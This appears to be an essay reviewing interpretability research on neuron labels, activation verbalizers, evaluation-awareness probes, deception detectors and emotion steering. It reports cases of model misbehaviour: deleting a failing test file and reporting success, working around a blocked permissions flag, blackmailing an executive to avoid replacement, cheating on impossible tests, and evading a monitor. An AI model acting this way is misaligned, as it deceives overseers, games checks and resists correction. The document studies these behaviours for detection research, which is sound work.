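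Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what those neurons add to the model's processing. They used a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author has a single function when judged by what it adds, even though the texts that activate it share no single topic.

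These figures depend on what counts as one concept. Cammarata says his estimate changes with this choice and with how many weak activations a researcher includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. One researcher might count this as a single concept with some related material, and another might count three concepts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons by what they predict. They had AI agents write the descriptions, then gave them to a judge model in three tests:

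- The judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with the judge's guesses. This recovered 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
- The judge wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

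The first test is fairly easy, because random text rarely contains the cases that would distinguish similar labels. For example, the description "grades" would score well even if the neuron responded only to what graders reward. The second is harder, because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token. The third shows that a description can do more than summarize passages already collected, though text written to fit a slightly wrong description might still activate the neuron strongly.

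Even accurate neuron labels may not give a short account of what a model is computing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many labels for each token, so a person or a program has to choose which ones to report, and that choice affects the account as much as the labels do.

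Facts also seem to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. People can understand what the individual neurons represent, but there is usually no single neuron for a fact, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected.

A neuron that responds to only one thing may also be a poor match for the concept a researcher cares about. When Shone and Dunlap picked neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People define "harmful" for their own purposes, and what a neuron responds to need not match that definition.

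### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders replace short labels with whole sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method as a round trip from an activation to text and back:

1. Researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record its activation h at one token.
2. An activation verbalizer, which is a modified copy of the same model, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description.
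3. An activation reconstructor, another modified copy, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training changes the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

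Their finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the mean.

This training doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. If the two copies learned to use "Tuesday" for every activation involving a grader, the reconstructions could be just as good. The verbalizer can also include false details without making the reconstructions much worse if the reconstructor learns to ignore them. And because the verbalizer is a full language model, it might detect that an activation involves grading and add what a model in that situation would plausibly be thinking.

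The descriptions also get some of their style from another model. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many passages, then trained the verbalizer to write similar summaries. They asked Claude to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each passage ended, and they acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. A description may read like a report of thoughts partly because the verbalizer learned to write that way before it was rewarded for good reconstructions.

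Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also mostly agreed with the features of sparse autoencoders, but the descriptions were often more specific, which made the comparison hard to score.

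They could also change a model's output by editing a description. For the couplet about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed other words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

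The best check was unplanned. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. The descriptions had therefore led to a correct prediction about the training data, which is outside the model.

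Errors are still common. In one case the verbalizer referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. In another, the text was about Korean historical records, but the verbalizer named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for testing individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

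The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text. They have no such record of what a model suspects or wants, so they can't measure the errors in descriptions of its thinking. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and looking for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

To check whether descriptions of test awareness changed when they should, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Descriptions mentioned a test less often or equally often in all eleven, though some differences were within noise. In 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, they found signs of awareness in two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The verbalizer's descriptions were right about the topic,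 but the label "aware of being evaluated" was wrong.

### When instruments disagree

If a verbalizer and a probe both measure awareness of being tested, their readings should usually agree. The system card for Mythos Preview compares the two. Anthropic ran automated audits, in which another model puts the target through difficult scenarios, and removed those that openly mentioned evaluation. It then applied the verbalizer just before each reply, and a grader looked for signs of awareness in the verbalizer's descriptions and in the replies. The grader found signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the reply didn't mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no signs.

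In ordinary coding sessions at the company, the verbalizer's output showed signs of awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. That is far lower than the rate in the audits, but the audits also involved much more dramatic situations. In one, the model was given the role of shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and asked to buy enriched uranium. Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

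The researchers built the probe by subtracting activations on prompts that described a situation from activations on prompts that also called it a test. They found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgements based on the verbalizer. One of the instruments may be bad, or they may be measuring different things. The probe might mostly track whether the text announces a test, and the researchers had removed the transcripts that did so. The verbalizer might respond to scenarios that seem contrived, and someone can find a scenario contrived without concluding that it is a test.

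Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged, and described four of them. Agreement between two different methods is better evidence than a flag from only one. But these four transcripts were chosen because the methods agreed, so they can't show how often the methods are right.

The verbalizer and the sparse autoencoder disagree more sharply in another case from the system card. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never referred to grading in its text, but the verbalizer produced phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'", and its descriptions of about 10% of the tokens concerned a grader. The sparse autoencoder had active features for knowingly breaking rules,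 but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader.

They were inclined to trust the verbalizer because the theme appeared on so many tokens, and they suspected that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to contain the relevant feature, which is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that results depend on which layer researchers examine. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the model that scored its answers. Descriptions from a layer just before the midpoint mentioned this scoring model, but descriptions from two thirds of the way through did not. Failing to find a feature at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

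However, repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. The finding that repeated claims are more often true is based on claims about the text, and a verbalizer that tends to read grading into coding tasks would do so on many tokens. Anthropic made this verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so it might have learned during training to associate tasks like this one with graders. The prompt also included a statement that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, and the activations could have carried that information throughout the task without the model worrying about a penalty.

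Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes by adding the word "not", and a similar test could separate these possibilities. Researchers could rerun the task with a prompt that discusses rewards at the same length but says that nobody will grade this work. If the verbalizer responds only to the topic, its descriptions should still mention worry about a penalty. If it tracks what the model expects to happen, its descriptions should mention that worry less, unless the model doesn't believe the prompt.

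## Is representing deception the same as intending to deceive?

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" has passed every test of its content. It responds to attempts to mislead someone, on any subject and in any format, and to nothing else. A developer who sees it become active still doesn't know whether the model is trying to mislead anyone, because a model needs the concept of deception for many other purposes. There are at least four cases:

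| What the model is doing | Example | Target of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about a lie | Summarizing a report on a fraud trial | The victims of the fraud |
| Modelling a character who lies | Predicting what the murderer in a detective story will tell the police | The police in the story |
| Playing a liar | Speaking as a con artist in a game that the user set up | Another character in the game |
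| Lying | Telling a user that all the tests passed, after deleting one that failed | The user |

Someone tries to mislead someone in every row, so an accurate deception feature could be active in all of them. The last row is the only one in which the intention belongs to the model, or at least to the Assistant character, and the only one in which a real person could end up with a false belief. A deception feature need not encode whose intention it is or whether a real person could be deceived. Emotion vectors track the feelings of other characters as well as the Assistant's, and a deception feature may likewise track deception by any of them.

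### Keeping track of what someone believes

To predict what a murderer will tell the police, a model has to distinguish what the police believe from what happened. It would also need this ability in order to strategically deceive a user. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct makes this distinction in very simple stories.

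In each story, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one of them believes a container holds, and told it to answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know. The model was right 95.7% of the time when neither person could see the other, and 99% of the time when the story specified who could see whom.

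The model seems to find the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the coffee.
3. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt. Attention heads match these copies with the stored ones and bring back the mark for "second drink".
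4. It uses that mark to find the second drink in the story, and answers "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers copied activations from a run on one story into a run on another. In one pair, the right answer was "tea" for the first story and "coffee" for the second. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the second story's answer from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had retrieved the drink by then. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which was the right answer in neither story. At that stage, the activations held only the drink's position, and the copied position pointed to the other drink in the second story. This result would be hard to explain without something like the marks.

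If a sentence in the story states that Bob can see Carla, the model creates another mark for this relation and uses it to update Bob's beliefs with what Carla did. Without such a sentence, the task requires little more than remembering who filled what, so the same mechanism could answer questions unrelated to belief. The stories in which one person watches another are better evidence that the model tracks beliefs.

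These findings show more than which concepts are active, because the activations connect a person with a proposition, such as Carla with "the coffee is in the cup". But the belief is Carla's, and a model can represent somebody's belief without sharing it. The same is presumably true of intentions. Even if the model represented the user's false belief, that wouldn't show that it wanted the user to have it, since a teacher who is about to correct a pupil's mistake also represents the pupil's false belief.

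### Why it is hard to find a clear case of lying

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which a model is definitely deceiving someone and examples in which it definitely isn't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we don't yet have such examples. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

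Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex or a habit. An opossum that plays dead fools predators, but it probably has no view about what they will think. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, having learned only that whining gets the door opened. The owner could test this by looking sceptical. A dog trying to change the owner's mind should then try something else, while a dog with a habit should go on whining. Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like the dog with a habit.

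A loan-screening model trained by Farquhar and colleagues is harder to classify. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, and another copy of the model used those descriptions to reject them. The model may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some applicants more harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was narrow, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

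Other examples come from roleplay. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, which MASK counts as dishonest. But it also described its posture as "ramrod straight" and mentioned its unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When they told a model to stop roleplaying and talk about itself, it almost always went back to its real identity. Smith and colleagues concede that a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until somebody asks.

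A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, hoping to get it to lie about its identity. They then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so the researchers doubt that Gemini was just following instructions. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere.

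Smith and colleagues asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and instructed it to reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to say so. Perhaps the model was looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying, or perhaps it wanted to deceive the user but lacked the skill to hide it.

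Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's definition of belief, but it doesn't settle whether their examples show an intent to deceive. We normally need to know two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions to work out the third. We can infer what a dog believes about an unattended sausage from how it behaves, because we know that dogs want sausages. We don't have comparable knowledge of what language models want. We would expect the same reply from Gemini whether it believed that the President was real and wanted to hide the breach, or believed that the scene was fiction and wanted to write it well.

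Further tests would usually separate two such explanations, but tests on a chat model tend to change what they measure. A new prompt may change the model's belief or start a new roleplay. A chat model also only produces text, so researchers can't catch it acting on a belief that it denies. With agents, researchers can compare what the model does with what it says. A model that deletes a failing test and then reports success has at least done something that its report leaves out. For this reason, Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models on realistic tasks.

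They consider several ways around the problem and find that most run into it again. Researchers could look for statements the model knows are false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what it knows and decide whether fiction counts. They could train a false belief into a model, but would have to check that it had acquired the belief. They could also label a reply as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. These labels are fairly reliable for current models, but a detector tested only on them might have learned to detect written plans, and would then miss a model that deceives without writing one.

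### How much a flag is worth

Even a detector with known and impressive error rates could mislead its users. Suppose a deception feature is active in 90% of deceptive turns and only 2% of other turns, and that one turn in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 turns, there would be 100 deceptive ones, and the feature would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 2% of the other 99,900 turns, or 1,998. The chance that a flagged turn is deceptive is therefore

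(0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

or about 4%. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09% before half of the flagged turns were deceptive.

The share of flagged turns that are deceptive depends heavily on how common deception is where the developer uses the feature. In a set of tasks where one turn in ten is deceptive, about 83% of the turns the same feature flags would be deceptive. A figure from a test that often provokes lies therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use.

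A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates, both detectors would flag 81 of the 100 deceptive turns but only about 40 of the others, so about 67% of the turns flagged by both would be deceptive. But their mistakes would probably be related. Many of the first detector's false alarms would be turns in which the model was reading about a lie, modelling a liar or playing one, and a second detector that responds to the concept of deception would flag those turns too. A reviewer can quickly dismiss a summary of a fraud trial, but roleplay is harder to judge because a model playing a liar may write exactly what a liar would.

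The 90% and the 2% are also invented. To measure them for a real feature, a developer would need the clear examples that Smith and colleagues say are missing.

### Suppressing "deception" and claiming to be conscious

One widely cited kind of argument infers a model's attitude directly from a feature's label. It holds that if a model changes its answer when researchers suppress its deception features, the original answer must have been a lie. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) provide the evidence for an argument of this kind about consciousness in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, though they do not conclude that models are conscious.

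They first gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt telling it to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. While it replied, they steered it with sparse autoencoder features whose labels concerned deception and roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial, they picked two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified them all. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of the 50 with them amplified.

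Amplifying the roleplay features made claims of consciousness rarer, when it should have made them more common if the claims were a performance for the user. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the denials may be the performance. As further support, they tested the model on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Its truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it scored higher with suppression in 28 of 29 categories. The features might therefore affect honesty in general.

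There are several other explanations. One is that developers train chat models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features may only weaken that trained response. Berg and colleagues tested whether suppression also weakened other trained restraints, using violent, sexual and other discouraged topics, and found little change. This is evidence that suppression doesn't weaken the model's training in general, but suppression could still weaken the denial of consciousness specifically.

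The steering might also have made the model more inclined to say yes to anything, though Berg and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they replaced the prompt about focusing with one about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, the model never claimed to be conscious, however they steered it. A strong bias towards "yes" should have produced such claims there too, but a weak one might have changed the answer only after the prompt about focusing, when the model was already close to saying yes.

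Berg and colleagues raise a third possibility. People have written a great deal about their inner lives, and a model could imitate this writing without representing the imitation as roleplay. Suppressing roleplay features would then leave the imitation intact.

Amplifying the features may also have made the model write about deception without making it intend to deceive. With them amplified, one reply included the sentence "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness." The model might write this if steering had added the idea of pretence to its activations. One of the features had a label about concealing the model's artificial nature. If amplifying it had given the model that aim, the model should have claimed to be human or conscious, but under amplification it tended to insist that it was a program.

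The TruthfulQA result doesn't decide between these explanations. It compares two steered versions of the model, so it can't show whether suppressing the features made the model more truthful than usual or amplifying them made it less truthful. And a wrong answer is a lie only if the model represents the correct one. To show that the features control honesty, researchers would have to select questions that the unsteered model reliably gets right, amplify the features, and find evidence that the model still represents the correct answer while giving a false one. This test would be much harder to run on questions about consciousness, because nobody knows the correct answers.

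### A workaround that the verbalizer called legitimate

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes an episode in which the model found that a permissions flag was blocked and worked around the block. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but the activation verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate, so the two instruments suggest different attitudes to the same act.

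The features and the verbalizer's description are two readings of the activations that don't contradict each other, even though they suggest different conclusions. A reader who saw only the features would probably conclude that the model knew it was breaking a rule and meant to hide it, while the description alone would lead them to conclude that it had made an honest mistake about what it was allowed to do. The readings are compatible because a person has to think about rule-breaking to decide that a shortcut doesn't break the rules.

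The model may also have represented the workaround as a violation and prepared an excuse, much as people often do, and the verbalizer may have picked up that excuse. Or the verbalizer may have made up the justification, as it sometimes makes up details of a text.

Researchers could rerun the task with an explicit statement that the block covers workarounds. If the model had taken the workaround to be legitimate, this should stop it. If it carried on, ignorance of the rule would no longer be a plausible explanation. Researchers could also ask the model for a full list of the steps it took. A model with nothing to hide should include the workaround about as often as any other step, while a secretive one should leave it out more often, especially when the reader could undo the workaround. These tests examine how the model uses the concepts of a violation and a secret, which their activation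 alone doesn't reveal.

### Thoughts that a model can use

People can report and reason about only some of what their brains process. You adjust your posture while reading without noticing, but you can describe a plan for dinner, change it and draw conclusions from it. According to global workspace theory, information becomes accessible in this way when it enters a workspace shared by many specialized brain processes. If language models have something similar, it might distinguish a thought a model holds from information it merely encodes.

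Gurnee and colleagues looked for a workspace in Claude models with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation affects the activation at the final layer, now and at later tokens, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

They then multiply a new activation by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into scores for words. This produces a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not it is about to say them. The directions for these words define what the researchers call the J-space. About 25 of these directions are typically active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

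Their experiments with Spanish passages show the difference this makes. The researchers swapped Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It must have had information about the language that the swap didn't affect, which it used to write but not to answer questions.

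The same thing happened with the length of a line of text. The model could break lines in the right place without any number appearing in the J-space, and changing the numbers there did not affect where it broke them. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) considers whether the J-space might be like a scoreboard, displaying the state of a game without affecting it. The exchanges are evidence against this. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues split the directions for various concepts into two parts, one inside the J-space, with only 6–7% of the variance, and one outside it. Exchanging the smaller part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the larger part.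 Dehaene and Naccache find several close similarities with the workspace in the human brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

This suggests a functional test. A model holds a thought, in this sense, if it can report the content, reason from it and use it for whatever task comes up, and if changing the content changes all three. A deception feature that passed would do more than respond to passages about lies. A word can appear in the J-space without passing, as "Spanish" did while the model was continuing the passage, when it had no effect.

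Passing the test also wouldn't show whether the model intends what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. As it read the emails, the words near the top of the list included "leverage" and "blackmail", but it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Thinking of blackmail is part of both recognizing the opportunity and deciding against it.

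The list also included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In those runs it formed the intention to blackmail, at least by any behavioural standard. In most of the others it still refused, often on ethical grounds. The word "blackmail" could have been present in both kinds of run, so a monitor would have to identify the word's role in the model's decision.

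A related limit, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the lens lists separate concepts without showing how they fit together. For example, "trick" and "user" could both appear because the model plans to trick the user or because it suspects the user is tricking it.

Another result shows that such words could easily mislead a monitor. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in coding tests. On ordinary requests for code, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent at the start of its replies, but not in a normal model. However, these words were already prominent after the first stage of training, when the model had only learned from documents describing such exploits and had not yet been rewarded for using them. At that stage, the words may have reflected the content of those documents rather than what the model was disposed to do.

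### Whose thought is it?

The workspace is more helpful for telling roleplay from lying. When a system prompt told Claude to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly just as its turn began. They didn't when the prompt identified it as Claude, or in the base model, which had not been through post-training. The post-trained model seems to keep a record that it is speaking as someone else. If so, researchers could look for these words when a model assures the President that the documents are safe. Their presence would support the view that the model was playing a liar.

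It wouldn't rule out a lie, however. "Fictional" also appears when a model suspects a scenario is a test, and a model that recognizes a test may still try to mislead the people running it. In that case, real evaluators would hold a false belief even though the President was fictional.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the base model has a workspace but no consistent point of view. Some prompts had users mention a recent death while asking for practical help. The base and post-trained models both expressed sympathy in their replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" were more prominent in the post-trained model while it was still reading the message. Post-training seems to fill more of the workspace with the Assistant's reactions. A thought in the workspace therefore isn't necessarily the Assistant's, and in a base model it may not belong to anyone.

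Experiments on descriptions of experience support a similar conclusion. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude used flatter and more mechanical language to describe both its own experience and that of an imagined person opening a letter. The J-space seems to support talk about experience in general, so it is risky to treat a change in a model's claims about itself, such as the one Berg and colleagues produced, as evidence about that model in particular.

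### Asking the model

If a model can report what is in its workspace, researchers might ask it whether it means to deceive anyone. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that they might have implanted a thought, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the question. Claude reported a thought about lightning, and in most trials with other concepts it also reported the concept they had added. It didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the direction wasn't simply forcing it to say the word at every opportunity.

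Results for smaller, open models are less encouraging. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied whether Llama 3.1 8B could tell that they had altered its activations. It appeared to succeed on a yes-or-no question, but a general shift in the scores it gave to possible answers explained all of this success. *Introspection or entropy?* describes how to check for such a shift by injecting a concept, asking the model an unrelated factual question, and seeing whether it becomes more likely to answer "yes" to that too. It concludes that current open models meet neither of its two conditions for introspection. But a bias towards "yes" can't explain why Claude named lightning, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

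Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Models could seem to introspect under a looser definition but fail this one. For example, a model that infers a high temperature from its own erratic sentences is using evidence available to any reader. Binder and colleagues found some evidence that models do have an advantage over outsiders, because a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

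Song and colleagues propose a standard under which a model's statement that it believed a workaround was legitimate is useful only if it is more reliable than another model's guess from the same transcript. Researchers can measure this for thoughts they implanted themselves, because they know the right answer, but they don't have one for an intention that arose during a task. If that intention was to deceive, the model also has a reason to deny it, even if it can introspect well.

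## Does a labelled feature affect behaviour as its label predicts?

Researchers also need a test that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. They can use steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and watching what the model does. If the label "desperate" is right, strengthening the feature should make the model act more desperately, as representationalists predict, and weakening it should have the opposite effect. If a feature is part of a belief that someone is running a test, suppressing the feature should make the model behave less carefully. Both predictions come from common-sense psychology.

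### What can go wrong with steering

Steering with one feature also changes the readings of others. If researchers add a·v to an activation, its reading on another direction u changes by

a × (length of v) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the "desperate" vector has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction for deadlines. Steering then raises the deadline reading by 30% as much as the "desperate" one, and if the model starts cutting corners, the deadline may be the reason.

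The effect also depends on the strength of the intervention, which researchers usually express as a fraction of the length of a typical activation. A weak intervention may do nothing, and a strong one can make the model write nonsense or put it in a state that never occurs in normal use. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is therefore poor evidence about what the feature normally does.

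Steering a model along any direction might make it behave badly, whatever the direction's label, so researchers need to compare a feature with unrelated directions of the same size. For some of its tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic made control directions from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". If a direction about trains caused as much misbehaviour as one labelled "desperate", the label would not explain the misbehaviour.

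A change in what a model decides to do is a better test of a feature's label than a change in the reading for the labelled concept. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering increased the reading for the intended emotion in all nine models it covers, but an increase is unsurprising when steering has just added that emotion. The sizes of the increases are also poor evidence of how strongly each model represents emotion. They ranged from about 17 to 7,591 at similar steering strengths, largely because the models' activations have different geometries.

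### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues ran this better test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the vectors they had made from the model's stories about 171 emotions. They had told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the "desperate" vector had to come from what the characters did, said and thought.

In a test with doses of Tylenol, the "afraid" reading rose with the dose and the "calm" reading fell. In another version, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, although the user was equally cheerful in both cases. This reading therefore seems to depend on how dangerous the situation is rather than on how the user claims to feel.

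For the main experiment, the researchers used a version of the staged blackmail scenario in which the executive with the affair is about to replace the model with another AI system. They used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version suspected a test too often ever to attempt blackmail. Steering at a strength of 0.05 had large effects:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
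| None | 22% |
| Adding "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtracting "desperate" | 0% |
| Adding "calm" | 0% |
| Subtracting "calm" | 66% |

General damage to the model probably wouldn't make blackmail more common when researchers add a vector and less common when they subtract it. But a small push along an unrelated direction might, so these figures don't show that the effect is specific to desperation. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from emotion in general or from whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers also compared six versions of the prompt without steering, and the "desperate" reading was generally higher on those that led to more blackmail. This suggests that the state plays a part in the model's ordinary decisions, though six prompts is a small sample.

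Anger had a less simple effect, with blackmail most common at a strength of about 0.025 and rarer above that. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts about it. Both results would make sense in a person, but few people would have predicted the strength at which anger's effect would peak.

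The researchers also gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. One task required a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The unsteered model cheated in 30% of runs, and otherwise tended to report that the time limit was too strict. With "desperate" added at 0.05, it cheated in every run. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, and in one such run the model exploited this by checking ten of them and applying a formula that gives wrong totals for unevenly spaced lists.

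The text of that run contained no clear signs of desperation. When the researchers subtracted "calm" instead, the model's output included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and speculation about whether it was supposed to cheat. If the "desperate" vector merely made the model write like a desperate person, it should have affected the style at least as much as the decision. It changed the decision without visibly changing the style, as one would expect of a state that guides action.

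*Gemotions*, a replication on the open model Gemma 4 31B with 100 runs per condition, found much smaller effects. The model attempted blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. All three changes are in the predicted direction, but each rate has a standard error of about three or four percentage points, so they could easily be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

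### Whose desperation is it?

The vectors aren't specific to the Assistant character. When an excited user wrote to Claude, the "calm" vector was inactive on the user's message and active on Claude's restrained reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotional tone of the reply correlated more strongly with readings at the last token before the reply (0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (0.59).

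They then examined dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant had different emotions. The model used nearly the same direction for the speaker's emotion whether the person or the assistant was speaking. It used a second direction, almost at right angles to the first, for the other party's emotion. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference, so the model seems to represent emotions in the same way for any character.

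The researchers also looked for a lasting record of each character's mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them, or talked about something else. The classifier did well on new examples of the same kinds, but on ordinary text it responded to passages with little emotional content. If the model does track a character's mood, it may do so by retrieving it from the earlier text when the mood is relevant. The vectors follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

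A high "desperate" reading is therefore evidence that desperation is relevant to the text the model is about to write, but we have to check who is speaking before attributing the desperation to anyone. In the blackmail runs, the Assistant character made the decision, so it is reasonable to describe the Assistant as acting desperately, though it would be a mistake to infer that the network behind it is desperate.

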